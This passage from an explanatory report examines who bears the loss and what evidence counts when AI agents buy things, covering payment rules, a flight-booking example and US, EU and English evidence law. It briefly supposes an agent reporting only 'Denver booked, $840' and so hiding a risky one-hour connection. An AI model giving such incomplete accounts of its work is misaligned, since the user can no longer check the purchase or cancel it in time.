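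Another common defense is 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuing bank examines the buyer's device and may ask for a code. If the check succeeds, the issuing bank usually bears the fraud loss. FBT Gibbons explains that 3-D Secure often treats an agent as suspicious because it runs in a data center and doesn't type or move a mouse. The bank then texts a code, which the agent may be unable to receive. Some systems avoid this problem by linking the payment to an earlier check of the cardholder.

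Even perfect proof of identity would not settle most of the hard cases. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says it is largely unresolved how merchants, issuing banks and agent platforms divide losses, except in cases of straightforward fraud. Worldpay has a commercial interest in the problem because it processes payments and sells tools for detecting agents, but the missing dispute codes support its point.

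In practice, merchants often bear the loss. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift it to the agent platform by contract, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks also risks penalties or losing its payment processor. A small shop may therefore prefer to refund an unwanted coffee machine even when it has a good defense.

There seems to be no public count of disputes over agents' purchases. The news aggregator AllMind AI reports that Visa handled 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, but that increase can't be attributed to agents. Even the card networks may struggle to count disputes involving agents without a separate code for them.

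Some payments have no chargeback process. Coinbase's x402 lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle immediately and give the buyer no right to reverse them. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but they normally do so for the authorities, not for a customer who received the wrong item. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* likewise says there is no established way to reverse a bad payment when money moves through chains of agents. A user who wants refunds to be possible should therefore restrict which payment methods the agent can choose.

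### Europe and the UK

Under EU and UK law, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. If the payer denies consenting, the provider must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The provider must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer has up to 13 months to report it.

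These rules also require strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means checking two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee, and an instruction such as "find a hotel for under €300" includes neither. If the provider doesn't require strong authentication, the payer generally bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they committed fraud.

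Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had completed live purchases with independent European merchants in line with these requirements. The system uses passkeys, which let a user approve an instruction with their device's fingerprint or face check. A passkey record is therefore good evidence that the user approved the instruction.

European law offers two further remedies, both limited. A payer can reclaim an authorized card payment within eight weeks if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with an open-ended instruction, but would be little help with a purchase below a stated cap. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card issuer share liability for a merchant's breach or misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The customer still needs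 a valid claim against the merchant, and may lose the protection if an agent platform takes the payment and then buys the item from the merchant.

### The one-hour connection

A purchase can pass every check and still be bad, as Goodwin's flight example shows. Suppose a traveler signs a mandate for a one-way ticket from Lisbon to Denver on June 12, with at most one stop, for up to $900 from any of three airlines. The agent pays $840 by credit card for a ticket through Newark. The traveler has one hour there to go through immigration and customs, recheck a suitcase and reach the next flight.

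| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | The route, date, price, airlines and number of stops the traveler allowed | Whether a short connection was acceptable |
| Original prompt | Any wishes missing from the mandate, such as "I'm bringing my mother, who walks slowly" | What the traveler would have answered if asked |
| Airline's order | The flight times, the fare rules and whether both flights are on one ticket | Why the agent chose this itinerary |
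| Payment record | A valid token paid $840 | Whether the purchase suited the traveler |
| Saved search results | The other flights the agent could have bought | How much the traveler valued a lower price |
| Agent's reasoning | Whether it mentioned the connection time | Whether it overlooked anything it didn't write down |

The traveler would probably lose a claim of unauthorized use. They gave the agent the card, the purchase met every limit, and AP2's dispute checks would all pass. A court might decide that the agent lacked actual authority because no reasonable agent would think the traveler wanted this ticket. Even then, apparent authority would make the traveler liable under Regulation Z.

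A claim that the airline failed to deliver as agreed is no stronger if both flights operate on time, because the airline sold two flights with a one-hour gap and provided them. The result could change if the airline's website had promised to transfer the suitcase automatically and the traveler had a saved copy of that promise to cite. The number of tickets also matters, because an airline that sold both flights on one ticket will normally rebook a passenger who misses the second, but a passenger with two separate tickets may have to buy another.

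The mandate shows only that the $840 itinerary was one of many tickets that would satisfy it, not whether choosing it was reasonable. To judge the choice, someone has to compare that itinerary with the alternatives and with what travelers ordinarily need.

If the saved results include a ticket with a three-hour connection for $865, the agent took a serious risk of a missed flight to save $25, even though the safer ticket was within the budget. That would be good evidence of a poor choice. If every other ticket cost more than $900, buying the risky one is easier to defend, though a careful agent would have asked first. Fares change constantly, so without the saved results it may be impossible to tell which situation the agent faced. The airport's published minimum connection time would also help, as would evidence that the traveler had accepted similar connections before.

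This evidence is most useful in a claim against the company that provided the agent. According to Goodwin, the payment statutes do not resolve such a claim, so the outcome depends on general legal principles and the facts of each case. The provider's terms may put all responsibility on the user, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court could find such a term unconscionable and refuse to enforce it.

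Some card issuers may also choose to cover agents' errors. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The terms of that protection would determine whether a ticket counts as incorrect when the agent followed every instruction in buying it.

A booking problem is usually cheapest to fix when the traveler notices it quickly. For flights to or from the US booked at least a week ahead, an airline that takes payment immediately must generally give a full refund to a customer who booked directly and cancels within 24 hours. An agent that sends the full itinerary at once, with the connection time clearly visible, gives the traveler a chance to cancel in time. If it reports only "Denver booked, $840", the traveler may not discover the one-hour connection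 until check-in.

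## Using the records in court and arbitration

The firm has paid for the first 200 chairs but refuses to order more, so the dispute is about the duty to reorder every year, not about payment. If the seller sues, the rules of evidence determine which records a judge or jury may consider.

The case would probably start in a state court, because two missed reorders come to $56,800 and a federal court can hear an ordinary contract claim between companies from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Most states model their evidence rules on the Federal Rules of Evidence, though some lack the newer provisions on electronic records.

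Under Section 13 of UETA, a court may not exclude a record or signature solely because it is electronic. The official comment adds that the party offering the record must still lay the usual foundation by showing the facts that make it admissible.

### Relevance and authentication

A record is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case somewhat more or less likely. The log entry for the agent's acceptance at 10:03:15 easily meets this test. Contract law can still limit how a relevant record is used. If the seller's terms say that they are the complete agreement, the Uniform Commercial Code generally bars a party from using earlier messages to contradict them. The firm might then be unable to use a message that called the chairs a one-time purchase to contradict clause 12, which contains the reorder duty. It could still use the message to show that the seller knew the firm was mistaken.

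To authenticate a record, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing the process or system that produced the record and showing that it gives accurate results. For the chair log, an engineer could explain how the harness captures each message, which clock it uses and what happens when a write fails.

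*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on the *Texas Law Review*'s website, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. Almost all concerned data from phones, computers and similar devices. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of the cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned the more familiar method of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

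Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person sign a certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies, and the certificate can show that the copy's hash matches the original's. A matching hash proves that the firm's lawyers have an exact copy of the chair log, but not that the original was accurate.

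A vague certificate may fail to authenticate records. In one case from the essay, a Mississippi federal court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another, a New York federal court refused to admit all of the government's spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the certificate did not establish the information's source or reliability. An operator's certificate should therefore describe the harness, its version and any known gaps in its logging.

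### Hearsay and machine-generated data

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so data that a machine produced without anyone asserting anything usually aren't hearsay.

A US appeals court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side, and the prosecution offered a Google Earth image with a tack at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The court held that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed and labeled it automatically, but would have been if a person had done so. The remaining objection, that the program might be wrong, is a matter for authentication.

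Like the automatic tack, most entries in the chair log came from software, including the times, the hash of the terms and the error from the first download. But if a manager typed "legal has approved these terms" into an approval field, that entry is a person's statement, even though the harness stored it.

The business-records exception in Rule 803(6) can admit such a statement if:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event
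- the business kept the record as part of its regular activity
- making such records was its regular practice
- a custodian or other qualified witness, or a certificate, confirms these facts
- the other side does not show that the source or the method was untrustworthy

The bank's record of the $28,400 payment should easily qualify as a business record, but an explanation that the firm asks its agent to write after the seller complains probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as a business record because such reports were mainly useful in litigation.

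The exception also doesn't cover everything inside a business record. If the firm's log contains a message from the seller, the log may prove that the message arrived, but the firm needs a separate reason to use the message to prove that its contents are true.

### What an agent's sentences count as

A sentence from a language model reads like a person's assertion, though no person wrote it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It considers the risk closer to that of an unreliable expert. Courts have not settled whether the rule applies, and the answer depends partly on why a party offers the sentence.

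| Sentence | Who offers it, and why | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We accept 200 chairs at $142 each," from the firm's agent | The seller, to prove acceptance | Not hearsay, because the words have legal effect whether or not they assert anything true |
| "You can cancel at any time," from the seller's agent | The firm, to prove what the seller told it | Not hearsay, because the firm only needs to show that the agent wrote it |
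| "We have shipped to this buyer before," from the seller's agent | The firm, to prove earlier dealings | Probably admissible against the seller as its own statement |
| "The buyer wants a single order," from the written reasoning of the firm's agent | The firm, to prove what it wanted | Doubtful |

The third row depends on Rule 801(d)(2), under which a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The rule covers statements by the party's "agent or employee" and by a person the party authorized to speak. Software doesn't fit either category well, because it isn't a person or an agent in the legal sense. The better argument is that the seller made the statement itself, using software as its tool, which is how the comment to UETA section 9 treats electronic agents. The rule also covers statements that a party has adopted, for example when its employee reads the software's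 message and repeats it to a customer.

Whether an AI agent's message counts as a statement matters little when a party offers the other side's messages. If the seller's agent made a statement for the seller, it is not hearsay when the buyer offers it against the seller under Rule 801(d)(2). If no person made a statement, there is no hearsay either, but the buyer would still have to show that the output was reliable enough to prove earlier dealings.

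The classification matters more when a firm offers its own agent's sentences. If they count as the firm's statements, the firm can't use Rule 801(d)(2) to offer them in its own favor and needs a hearsay exception. If they count as machine output, the firm avoids the hearsay rule but has to defend the reliability of a model that sometimes invents facts. A firm that claims its agent accepted an offer by mistake will also find it awkward to rely on the same agent's reasoning.

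After a record is admitted, the court or arbitrator must still decide how much weight it deserves. The seller could challenge it by pointing to missing entries, a copy that differs or the operator's control of the signing key. A log shouldn't get extra weight for being detailed and plausible, since careful readers in the tests by Dai and colleagues missed many falsified logs.

### Proposed Rule 707

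The committee has been drafting a rule to stop parties from avoiding the reliability tests for experts by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert witness. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

The version of Rule 707 published in August 2025 applied these requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". After public comments, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers "a product of artificial intelligence", requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could instead rely on other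 proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee did not send this version out for comment. It planned to hear from technical and legal experts in the fall, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. The committee seems not to have made a decision on Rule 707 at the October meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the project goes ahead, the rule can't take effect before December 2029.

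Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 think current law leaves a gap that parties can exploit. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that current law already lets them do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already doing without experts, especially in criminal cases.

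Opponents of the rule doubt that there is a problem to solve. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the rule in 2025. One witness searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and had found none as of January (US Courts hearing packet, 2026). Others objected to the wording, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which pointed out that "machine-generated evidence," read literally, includes a computer printout.

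Proposed FRE 707 would probably not cover an ordinary transaction log, even under the first draft. An employee who watched the screen and testified that the agent accepted 200 chairs at 10:03:15 would be describing an event, not giving an expert opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) likewise describes the rule as limited to output that amounts to expert opinion. Proskauer suggests that the rule would extend to all litigation involving algorithmic outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the text.

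The new draft's definition of AI covers a purchasing agent because it includes systems that make decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Some of what the agent writes could therefore fall under the rule. If the agent estimates in its reasoning that $142 is 12% below the market price, and the seller offers that estimate to prove the market price, the seller is using the agent as an appraiser. An AI auditor's finding that a particular sales message caused the agent to accept would also be an expert conclusion. In its draft note, the committee tells courts to consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

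### Claims that a record is fake

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c), which covers fabrications made with generative AI, including fake text. A party who claims an item was fabricated this way would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft would not cover a chair log that someone edited by hand.

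Deepfake challenges are rare so far. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey can't count fakes that nobody noticed, and it didn't cover logs. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of warning signs that includes inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and a missing original file. A firm that keeps only screenshots of a negotiation may therefore give its opponent a reason to demand more proof.

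### Electronic evidence in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation gives some electronic records a legal presumption, which the other side can rebut. To qualify, a record must come from a government-approved provider or use such a provider's certificate and approved equipment.

| Qualified record | What a court presumes | What a party must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic seal, a company's counterpart to a personal signature | The data are unchanged and came from the named company | That the sealed statement is true |
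| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data are unchanged | Who wrote the data, and whether other versions exist |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are unchanged and in the correct order | That the ledger includes every relevant event |

The 2024 amendment to the regulation added ledgers. One or more approved providers must create and manage a qualified ledger, so an ordinary public blockchain doesn't qualify. Courts can't reject a seal, timestamp or ledger solely because it is electronic or unqualified, but a party offering an unqualified one gets no presumption.

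If the chair seller were in Germany and had put a qualified seal on the terms, it could hardly accuse the firm of forging a copy that lacked clause 12 but carried a valid seal. A seal on the firm's own log would help the firm less, because the seller would probably argue that the log was wrong from the start.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a party offering computer evidence in a criminal case had to prove that the computer was working correctly. Computer Weekly reports that the current rule followed a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform.

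The Post Office scandal shows how badly this can go wrong. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran them. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* counts over 900 wrongful prosecutions for offenses such as theft and false accounting. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

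Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, little evidence is needed to rebut the presumption, and the party relying on the computer must then prove that its evidence is reliable. But the branch operators needed error reports and technical records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A shopper who disputes an AI agent's log would face a similar problem if only the agent's operator knew about faults in the harness. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes.

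The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a review of the rule. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. An agent's log would be hard to classify because the harness records sentences that a model generates.

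Some members of Parliament tried to move faster. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) explains that Amendment 61 would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal trials. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that a supporter complained in the House of Lords in February that a year had passed since the review opened. Parallel Parliament also records that, in the March debate, Lord Beamish asked the government to change the rules for civil cases too and called it an "absurdity" that the presumption would remain. A dispute over chairs is a civil case, so a reform limited to criminal trials would not affect it. English civil courts also admit hearsay, so the parties would argue mainly about how much weight to give it.

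### Lost and deleted logs

In the US, a legal hold must cover records within a party's control, which probably include the operator's logs if the firm has a contractual right to them.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence, such as an agent's log, because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, such as allowing evidence about the missing log. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable, or end the case, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Some state courts allow the jury to infer that lost evidence was unfavorable even if the party was only careless.

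If the operator's system deletes the chair log six months after the purchase, before anyone has complained, the firm would probably face no sanction. If the firm instead refuses the second order on March 10 and lets the system delete the log on March 20, it has failed to take the obvious step of stopping the deletion. Even then, Rule 37(e) may not apply if the seller has a complete copy of the exchange, because the copy replaces what the firm lost.

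Automatic deletion doesn't excuse a party that leaves it running. In litigation over the Google Play store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned chat history on. The judge later told the jury in Epic Games's case that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

A party can sometimes still prove the contents of a lost document. If every copy of the supply terms is gone, the seller can offer other evidence of clause 12, such as an employee's testimony, unless the seller lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith. Air Canada's problem in Moffatt's case was different, because the tribunal drew its inference from the airline's failure to offer evidence.

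### Arbitration and online schemes

Arbitrators generally don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. Under UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, they decide what evidence to admit and how much weight to give it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Whether an agent's sentence is hearsay would therefore rarely matter. A missing log might matter more, because the International Bar Association's widely used rules let arbitrators infer that a document would have hurt a party's case if that party fails to produce it on request without a satisfactory explanation. The rules don't require proof that the failure was intentional.

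Records can be harder to obtain in arbitration than in US courts. Arbitrators usually allow narrower requests, and they have less power over outsiders such as a model provider. The parties can reduce the problem by listing the records each must produce in their arbitration clause.

Arbitration is also becoming partly automated. Wolters Kluwer's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting and the Road to Automated* describes an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association for construction cases decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its reasoning and can revise the result before it becomes final. No engineer testifies in a documents-only case, so the file needs a written explanation of the log.

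Online schemes run by marketplaces are simpler still. The customer and the merchant upload what they have, and the marketplace compares it with its own order and delivery records. The reviewer may not know how to check a hash chain, so a readable copy of the order and the exact promise is probably more useful, with the original files available if the dispute moves to court.

### The evidence file for the chair purchase

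FBT Gibbons expects five things to decide most disputed purchases: the user's instruction, the agent's permissions when it acted, the reasons for its choice, the merchant's terms at that moment, and the payment authorization. In the dispute over the chairs, each side also needs the messages and proof that nobody has changed them. The table is for a case in a US court where both sides kept good records.

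| Item | What it proves | How a party could get it admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction and the settings on March 6 | The firm asked for up to 200 chairs at no more than $150 each and did not mention reorders | An instruction asserts no fact, so it isn't hearsay |
| Signed mandate | A key approved exactly 200 chairs, with a one-week expiry | A witness links the key to the firm |
| Messages and acceptance | What each agent proposed, and which offer the firm's agent accepted | The words have legal effect |
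| Supply terms and their hash | Whether the file the agent received contained clause 12 | A certificate confirms that the file matches the hash in the log |
| Seller's signed confirmation | The seller's system had the acceptance and the mandate before it confirmed the deal | The firm offers it as the seller's own statement |
| Outside timestamp on the log | Nobody changed the covered entries after March 6 | The timestamp service certifies its system |
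| Payment record | The firm paid $28,400 for the first order | The bank certifies it as a business record |
| Agent's written reasoning | Whether the agent wrote about clause 12 before accepting | The seller can offer it against the firm, but the firm may have trouble offering it |
| Manager's emails | When a person at the firm first read clause 12 | The seller offers them as the firm's own statements |

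FBT Gibbons thinks that the ability to reconstruct an agent's reasoning will be decisive in disputes over whether the agent exceeded its authority. That probably overstates the value of a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what led to its decision. In the chair purchase, the terms file and the seller's confirmation are stronger evidence because each helps to establish what the other side sent or received.

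The seller's case depends mainly on the terms, the acceptance and the manager's emails, which could show that the firm ratified the deal. The firm's case depends more on the mandate and the seller's confirmation.

The two sides don't need an engineer to authenticate every item. Before trial, either can ask the other to admit that a document is genuine, and under the federal rules a party that refuses without good reason may have to pay the cost of proving it. The dispute is over $28,400 a year, so agreeing on which copies are authentic would leave more of the budget for arguing over what "up to 200 chairs" meant.
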